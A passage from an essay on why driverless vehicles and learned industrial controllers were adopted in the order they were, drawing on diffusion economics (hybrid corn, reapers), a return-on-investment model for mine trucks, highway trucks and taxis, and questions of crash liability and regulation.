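Learning can be faster than that. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic and colleagues let a controller vary fan speeds and water valves at random within a safe range at a Google data center. Within a few hours it had learned a simple model of the server floor, which it then used to cool the floor more cheaply than the existing controllers did.

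The method spread across several of Google's data centers and to other companies. Meta reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, had cut its supply fans' energy use by 20 percent in a pilot. Meta trained the controller in a simulator, so the trial and error did not endanger real servers.

Ordinary buildings have been harder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites where DeepMind worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. Those are good percentages, but they don't appear to have led to wide use. A building that spends $500,000 a year on cooling would save about $50,000. An engineer still has to connect its sensors, correct faulty readings and agree on limits with the operators, and much of that work starts again at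 the next building. Google could spread the cost of similar work over some of the world's largest electricity bills.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

Chemical plants have automated most of their valves for decades. The usual controller adjusts a valve by a fixed formula, based on the gap between a reading and its target. Many plants also use model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the process. Engineers usually fit that model to data from tests on the plant, so it is partly learned, even though few people would call it AI. Qin and Badgwell, in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (2003), counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of the 1990s.

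Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, applied reinforcement learning to a job these methods had not handled. At a JSR chemical plant in Japan, operators were adjusting the valves of a distillation column by hand. They had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance. Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulator of the plant and checked its behavior against past operating data before connecting it to the real valves. The plant's ordinary control and safety systems stayed in place.

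The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without making any product outside its specification. It then stayed in service through the seasons, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023. The companies reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because a working conventional controller might also have saved some of the steam. But conventional control had failed on this column, so the plant's real alternative was manual control.

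The 40 percent steam saving at the first plant did not quickly lead to many orders. The next large project Yokogawa announced was in 2025 at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several learned controllers together run a unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa reported 10 to 15 percent less steam and chemical use there. Each new process needs its own simulator and safety checks. Most columns also already have a conventional controller that works well enough, so there is much less to save than at the first plant.

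## How far return on investment explains the order of adoption

The return to the business that uses a driverless vehicle helps explain why driverless trucks came to mines before highways, but not why robotaxis came before driverless highway trucks. On the assumptions below, the owner's annual gain from a busy highway truck is about twice that from a taxi. The order makes more sense as a result of developers' choices, which depend on the market a developer expects to win and how soon it can start selling. The business's return also leaves out much of the harm a crash does to other people, so it is a poor guide to when a driverless vehicle should go on the road.

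### Hybrid corn

The classic economic study of how a new technology spreads is about corn. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with it by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the figures for each state and crop district:

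P(t) = C / (1 + e^(−(a + b·t)))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year t, C is the ceiling that the share approaches, a sets the starting date, and b is the speed of the change. The share rises from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in four years if b is 1 and in eight years if b is 0.5.

According to Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, when hybrid corn reached an area depended on seed companies' expected profits, and how fast farmers adopted it depended on their own. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to earn the most. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so a 20 percent improvement added 10 bushels an acre where ordinary corn yielded 50, but only 4 where it yielded 20. Farmers switched faster where yields were higher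 and where each farm grew more corn.

In driverless trucking, the developer is like the seed company and the carrier is like the farmer. A robotaxi company that runs its own cars fills both roles, so it can start before any outside customer would find the system worth buying, as long as it expects the market to become profitable eventually.

Even in a promising market, adoption may be delayed until a supplier is ready. Seed companies entered the Southeast late, partly because the region's public experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s. Truck developers similarly had to wait for tractors with backup steering and brakes.

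### Reapers and bakeries

An innovation can be profitable for some adopters while it is unprofitable for others. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, criticizes the corn studies for treating farmers as too much alike. In the 1960s, David had studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper cost the same on any farm, so it paid only on farms with enough grain to cut. If it cost F a year and saved s in wages per acre, a farm needed at least F/s acres of grain to justify buying one. With invented figures of $20 a year and 50 cents an acre, the minimum is 40 acres.

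According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented their reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. David argued that most farms were too small to justify a reaper until Midwestern wages rose relative to its price. A well-informed farmer could therefore be right not to buy one.

The economist Alan Olmstead replied that farmers often shared reapers, so the relevant acreage was all the grain one machine could cut. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later found a surprisingly large number of small farms among the early buyers. A small carrier can similarly share a driverless truck by paying Aurora to move some of its freight under transportation as a service. Olmstead also noted that the reapers of the 1830s were crude and unreliable, so some farmers may have been waiting for a better machine.

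*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to computer vision. In its example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. The study's standard engineering costs are $1.765 million to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at the study's 5 percent discount rate, about 44 bakeries would have to share one system for the saved wages to cover those costs.

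Across American businesses, they found that only 23 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision might do went to tasks worth automating for an individual firm. If the AI system were worth twice as much as the worker, the share would rise only to 30 percent. Even with free data and computing and a small engineering team, it would reach just 49 percent, because so many tasks are scattered among small firms.

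The successor study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), allows for automating only part of a task. It estimates that work accounting for about 11 percent of the relevant pay is worth automating at firm level, mostly through partial automation. Good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but the last step to near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so leaving the hard cases to people is often more profitable.

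Driving is harder to divide between a machine and a worker. A system that handles 95 percent of the miles saves almost no wages if the driver has to stay in the cab for the other 5 percent. Hub-to-hub trucking is one of the few ways to automate part of a trip and still cut paid hours. Otherwise, the developer has to make the most expensive improvements in accuracy before the adopter saves anything on drivers.

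### The adopter's gain for a mine truck, a highway truck and a taxi

These ideas fit into a simple model. An adopter's yearly gain from one driverless vehicle is:

G = m(c − p) − m·r·L − K

In this formula, m is the miles driven in a year, c is the human driver's cost per mile, and p is the price of the driving system per mile. The failure rate r is the number of failures per mile, L is the adopter's average loss per failure, and K is the yearly cost of switching. A failure here is anything that stops the vehicle and costs its owner money, from a blocked sensor to a crash.

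| | Mine truck | Busy highway truck | Average highway truck | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per year, m | 60,000 | 225,000 | 85,991 | 47,700 |
| Driver's cost per mile, c | $10.00 | $1.028 | $1.028 | $1.34 |
| System's price per mile, p | $4.00 | $0.85 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Miles per failure, 1/r | 2,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Adopter's loss per failure, L | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
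| Switching cost per year, K | $29,000 | $16,800 | $13,900 | $14,600 |
| Yearly gain, G | $301,000 | $16,000 | −$1,500 | $8,000 |

The mileage and driver costs for highway trucks come from ATRI and Aurora, and those for taxis come from the earlier estimate for Waymo. All the failure figures are assumptions, as are the mine truck's mileage, driver cost and price. The mine truck's K is the cost of a $20 million radio network, control room and training program, spread over 70 trucks and ten years. For the highway trucks, K is the cost of extra handling, empty miles and a more expensive truck, minus savings on fuel and truck payments. For the taxi, it is the cost of the depot and cleaning. The taxi column is for a hypothetical fleet owner who rents the system at Aurora's truck price, which no robotaxi company has offered.

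The mine truck comes first by a wide margin because it replaces four drivers on a vehicle that covers few miles. Its weak point is K. A mine with seven trucks would pay about $286,000 a year for each truck and gain only $44,000. If the mine also had just five years of ore left, it would lose about $241,000 per truck per year, and the mine truck would fall to last place.

Whether a driverless highway truck earns a higher return than a robotaxi depends on how many miles the truck drives. Its return falls below the taxi's at about 160,000 miles a year, and it loses money below about 98,000. The average American truck drives less than this break-even mileage, which is equivalent to the smallest farm size at which a reaper is worth buying.

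The system's price matters almost as much. At 90 cents a mile, the taxi would gain more than even the busy truck, because each extra cent reduces the truck's annual gain by $2,250 and the taxi's by only $477. At 65 cents, the truck would gain about $61,000 a year and the taxi about $17,000. The taxi would also come out ahead if a truck failure cost the owner a little over $2,000 on average, instead of $1,000.

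A positive gain doesn't always mean that an adopter should buy now. David describes a model in which a firm compares the profit it would lose by waiting with what it would save. If k is the price of the equipment and i the interest rate, the firm should buy once

yearly gain before equipment costs > i·k + expected fall in k over the year

Suppose a driverless truck costs $50,000 more than an ordinary one, and the interest rate is 8 percent. Waiting a year saves the carrier $19,000 if it expects that extra cost to fall by 30 percent, and $29,000 if it expects the cost to halve. A busy truck gains about $27,000 a year before this cost, so the carrier should buy now in the first case and wait in the second. Aurora says its second-generation hardware costs less than half as much as the first, so a carrier has some reason to expect large price cuts. A fee per mile weakens the incentive to wait,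 because the developer then bears the risk that its hardware becomes obsolete.

### Five explanations

Driverless trucks began working in mines in 2008, robotaxis opened to the public in 2020, Kodiak's driverless trucks started in oilfields in 2024, and Aurora's started on highways in 2025. Each of five explanations implies an order in which these four should have appeared.

| Explanation | Order it implies |
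|---|---|
| Adopter's return | Mine, busy highway truck, taxi (oilfield return unknown) |
| Ease of the task | Mine, oilfield, highway, taxi |
| Severity of failure | Mine, oilfield, taxi, highway |
| Permission | Mine and oilfield, Texas highway, California taxi |
| Investors' patience | Developers with rich parents before independent startups |
| **Observed** | **Mine, taxi, oilfield, highway** |

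**The adopter's return** correctly predicts where mines fall in the order, but it wrongly puts busy highway trucks ahead of taxis. A developer can start with customers who gain more than average, so trucks' later arrival isn't explained by the average truck gaining less than a taxi, even if that made the market as a whole unattractive. Aurora found carriers with enough freight to keep its trucks busy and still launched more than four years after Waymo.

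**Ease of the task**, in the sense Otto's founders used, also predicts that highway trucks would come before robotaxis. Including the long stopping distances and duplicated hardware makes the explanation fit the outcome better, but few of the original forecasters counted them. The explanation deserves less credit when people redefine "easy" after the result is known than when they identify the difficulty in advance, as MIT Technology Review did in 2017.

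If **the severity of failure** sets the order, taxis should come before highway trucks, because a taxi on a city street carries far less energy and can usually stop where it is. But energy alone would put mine trucks last, because a haul truck weighing 500 tons loaded has nearly twice the energy at 25 mph that an 80,000-pound truck has at 65 mph. Mines adopted driverless trucks early because they could keep people out of the way. Severity also doesn't explain why slow oilfield trucks on private roads started almost four years after Waymo's public service. Perhaps nobody had tried hard enough earlier, since Kodiak began only in 2018.

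The need for regulatory permission explains why adoption on private sites differed from adoption on public roads, but it doesn't explain the order of robotaxis and long-haul trucks. California's robotaxis came before Texas's driverless trucks, even though California's rules were much stricter.

Investors' patience determined which companies survived, but it does not explain the order of adoption. Alphabet had enough money for both trucks and taxis, and it still removed the driver from its taxis first. Pony.ai did the same without a wealthy parent.

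### The developer's expected market

Robotaxis grew without first having to earn a good return because their developers expected a large market later. Waymo kept adding cars while the Alphabet division that includes it was losing billions of dollars a year. The adopter's present return can't explain that spending, but the way a seed company chooses which markets to enter can, because it weighs a market's size against the cost of entering it.

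Delay also lowers the return on an investment. If a developer's investors want 15 percent a year, a profit that arrives five years later is worth half as much today. Trucking would have to be twice as profitable as ride-hailing to make up for a five-year wait. In 2023, Waymo had taxis in service and was still waiting for a suitable truck, so it could reasonably choose taxis even if it believed trucks would eventually earn more.

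Aurora made the opposite choice from Waymo. Return on investment can still explain both choices because the companies faced different costs, since Aurora had no ride-hailing customers and no parent company to buy its cars. But if each developer's expected return can differ, this explanation can fit almost any choice, and nobody outside Waymo or Aurora has seen the forecasts the companies used.

David makes a related complaint about the debate over corn. Sociologists had objected that farmers also cared whether a new seed suited their existing practices. Griliches answered that such things affected profitability too, which in David's words "made the tent of 'profitability' bigger". The return model can be broadened in the same way. If an adopter refuses a vehicle that seems profitable, an economist can always say that K or L must have been higher than it looked. The model is informative only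 if someone estimates K and L before seeing what the adopter does.

### Human and organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect much of the delay to come from K. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) argues that the pace of change in society depends more on "the speed of human and organizational change" than on progress in AI's abilities. They still consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with previous general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet.

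Surveys of businesses give this view some support. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. Buying driverless trucks is a bigger commitment than a subscription that can be canceled next month, because the carrier has to change how it loads, inspects and dispatches its trucks.

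Factories are a closer comparison. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in a mandatory census survey used any AI in 2021. Larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that productivity at plants that adopted AI followed a J-curve, with output per unit of input falling before it rose. These plants built up unfinished stock, bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the early losses tended to grow faster afterward. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the necessary changes cause friction, "particularly for established firms."

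A J-curve means that K is highest at the start. Suppose a carrier spends $50,000 to integrate a new truck in the first year and then gains $16,000 a year from it. The carrier would need more than three years to recover the cost, even though the yearly gain looks good. It might reasonably let a competitor go first and learn from the competitor's mistakes.

Robotaxis also require less organizational change than driverless trucks, an advantage not counted in the return model. A passenger needs only an app, and the robotaxi company can design its own depots and procedures from the start. A truck developer has to fit into the habits of carriers, warehouses, truck stops and truck manufacturers. This could slow Aurora's growth considerably once it starts selling trucks to carriers in 2027.

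Organizational change seems to explain the pace of adoption better than the order. Mines changed whole sites to suit driverless trucks and still adopted them before anyone else, although they have been slow to convert their fleets. Aurora launched late mainly because it was still developing the ability to handle surface streets and construction zones.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of people defending the status quo to society's detriment. Injury data support that safety claim for Waymo's cars on city streets, but there is no comparable evidence for freeways or heavy trucks. Some resistance protects existing jobs and habits, but some is a response to this missing evidence.

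### What four cases can prove

Four cases can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking has about a 4 percent chance of being exactly right. If five independent explanations were each no better than a random ranking, the chance that at least one would fit exactly is 19 percent, or 47 percent if a writer tried three versions of each. An exact fit would therefore be weak evidence for an explanation, and none of the five fits exactly.

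The order also depends on whether we compare launch dates or development times. Google took 11 years from starting its car project to opening a driverless service to the public, Aurora took about eight to launch its trucks, and Kodiak took about six to reach the oilfield. By development time, the oilfield comes first, then the highway, then the taxi, as the difficulty of the tasks would lead us to expect. The later companies had better sensors and experienced engineers, so this doesn't prove the old forecast right.

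The cases are also not independent. Urmson led Google's car project before Aurora, and Kodiak uses much of the same software in oilfields and on highways. The cases also include only those in which a developer eventually launched. A proper test would include every site where a developer considered driverless vehicles and gave up, but no list of those sites exists.

Griliches could test the role of return much better because he could compare many areas adopting the same seed. Driverless trucks could provide similar data once they run on dozens of routes. If the adopter's return matters, carriers should switch fastest on long routes where freight is steady in both directions and drivers are expensive. If they switch fastest where the weather is good or where their managers already know the developer, return explains less than the model suggests. The evidence so far is enough to reject the claim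 that the technology with the highest return to adopters is always adopted first, but not to say how much each cause matters.

### Harm that the adopter doesn't pay for

The L in the model is the adopter's own loss. If a truck kills a motorist, the carrier may lose the truck, the load and some insurance money, while the motorist's family loses far more. A calculation of the truck's effect on the public would have to include the harm to everyone in L and subtract the harm that a human driver would have done.

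Suppose human truckers are in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, each killing one person. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the harm comes to about 19.5 cents a mile, or $44,000 a year for a busy truck. That is slightly more than the carrier saves by replacing the driver. But if the carrier and its insurer pay only the federal minimum of $750,000 for each death, they pay about 1.1 cents a mile, or $2,500 a year.

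| | Busy truck, twice as deadly as a human driver | Average truck, half as deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier's gain before the change in deaths | +$16,000 | −$1,500 |
| Change in what the carrier pays for deaths | −$2,500 | +$500 |
| Carrier's result | about +$13,000 | about −$1,000 |
| Result if the carrier bore the full value of the deaths | about −$28,000 | about +$7,000 |

A carrier that considered only its own return would wrongly buy the dangerous truck and refuse the safe one, because most of the harm falls on people outside the contract. The figures are illustrative, and a large carrier would often pay more than the legal minimum, but the gap between what the carrier pays and the total harm would have to shrink a great deal before its own return favored the right choices.

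Waymo also collects only part of the value of the crashes its taxis prevent, through lower claims or fares from riders who value safety. It estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes in 271 million miles, or about one a year for every seven cars. If each of those crashes would have cost society $100,000, a car prevents about $15,000 of harm a year, nearly twice the gain to the fleet owner in the model.

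### Liability, insurance and regulation

Economists usually propose making the company pay for the harm it causes. If courts charged a carrier the full $13 million for every death its trucks caused, L would equal the public's loss, and the carrier would refuse the dangerous truck. But the same rule has to cover crashes by human drivers. A carrier that paid in full for its truckers' crashes would save almost 10 cents a mile by switching to a system half as deadly. If carriers paid in full only for driverless crashes, the safer truck would look more expensive than the human driver it replaced, and the rule would delay its adoption.

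Courts can't get this exactly right. Some victims never sue, and others can't show which company was at fault. A startup can run out of money before it pays. Juries sometimes award damages that exceed the harm, as they may have in some of the large truck cases. A developer that fears such an award may hold back a system that would save lives.

Insurance can make up for part of this by turning a rare, enormous loss into a regular premium. A developer with a dangerous system would pay more for every mile it drove. But insurers can price the risk well only after they have data from enough miles, and they have no reason to charge for harm above the policy's limit. Raising the $750,000 minimum coverage for all trucks would make premiums reflect more of the harm without singling out driverless ones.

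Regulators can act before anyone has grounds to sue. Waymo's closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so there was no victim who could sue, yet California could still stop the cars. But regulators don't know the failure rate either, and showing that driverless trucks are no deadlier than human truckers would take about 200 million miles without a fatal crash. Regulators are also blamed more for approving a system that kills someone, which makes the news, than for delaying one that would have saved lives, because nobody can name the people it would have saved.

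The harm from delaying driverless trucks depends on the size of the fleet. At the fatal-crash rate of human-driven trucks, Aurora's planned 200 trucks would be in about two fatal crashes every three years. If they were half as deadly, keeping them off the road would lead to about one additional death every three years. For 10,000 trucks, the figure would be about 17 a year. This favors a slow start with close monitoring, since a small fleet can reveal problems while delay causes few deaths. But a year lost at the start may also delay the larger fleet by a year, so a regulator can't treat early delays as harmless.

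People may also reject driverless vehicles that are safer on average than human drivers. A motorist beside a driverless truck didn't choose the risk and gets little of the carrier's saving, so may reasonably ask for more than a small improvement in safety. Cruise lost its service after one badly handled accident. A developer that launches as soon as its own return turns positive therefore risks losing public permission for both itself and its competitors.
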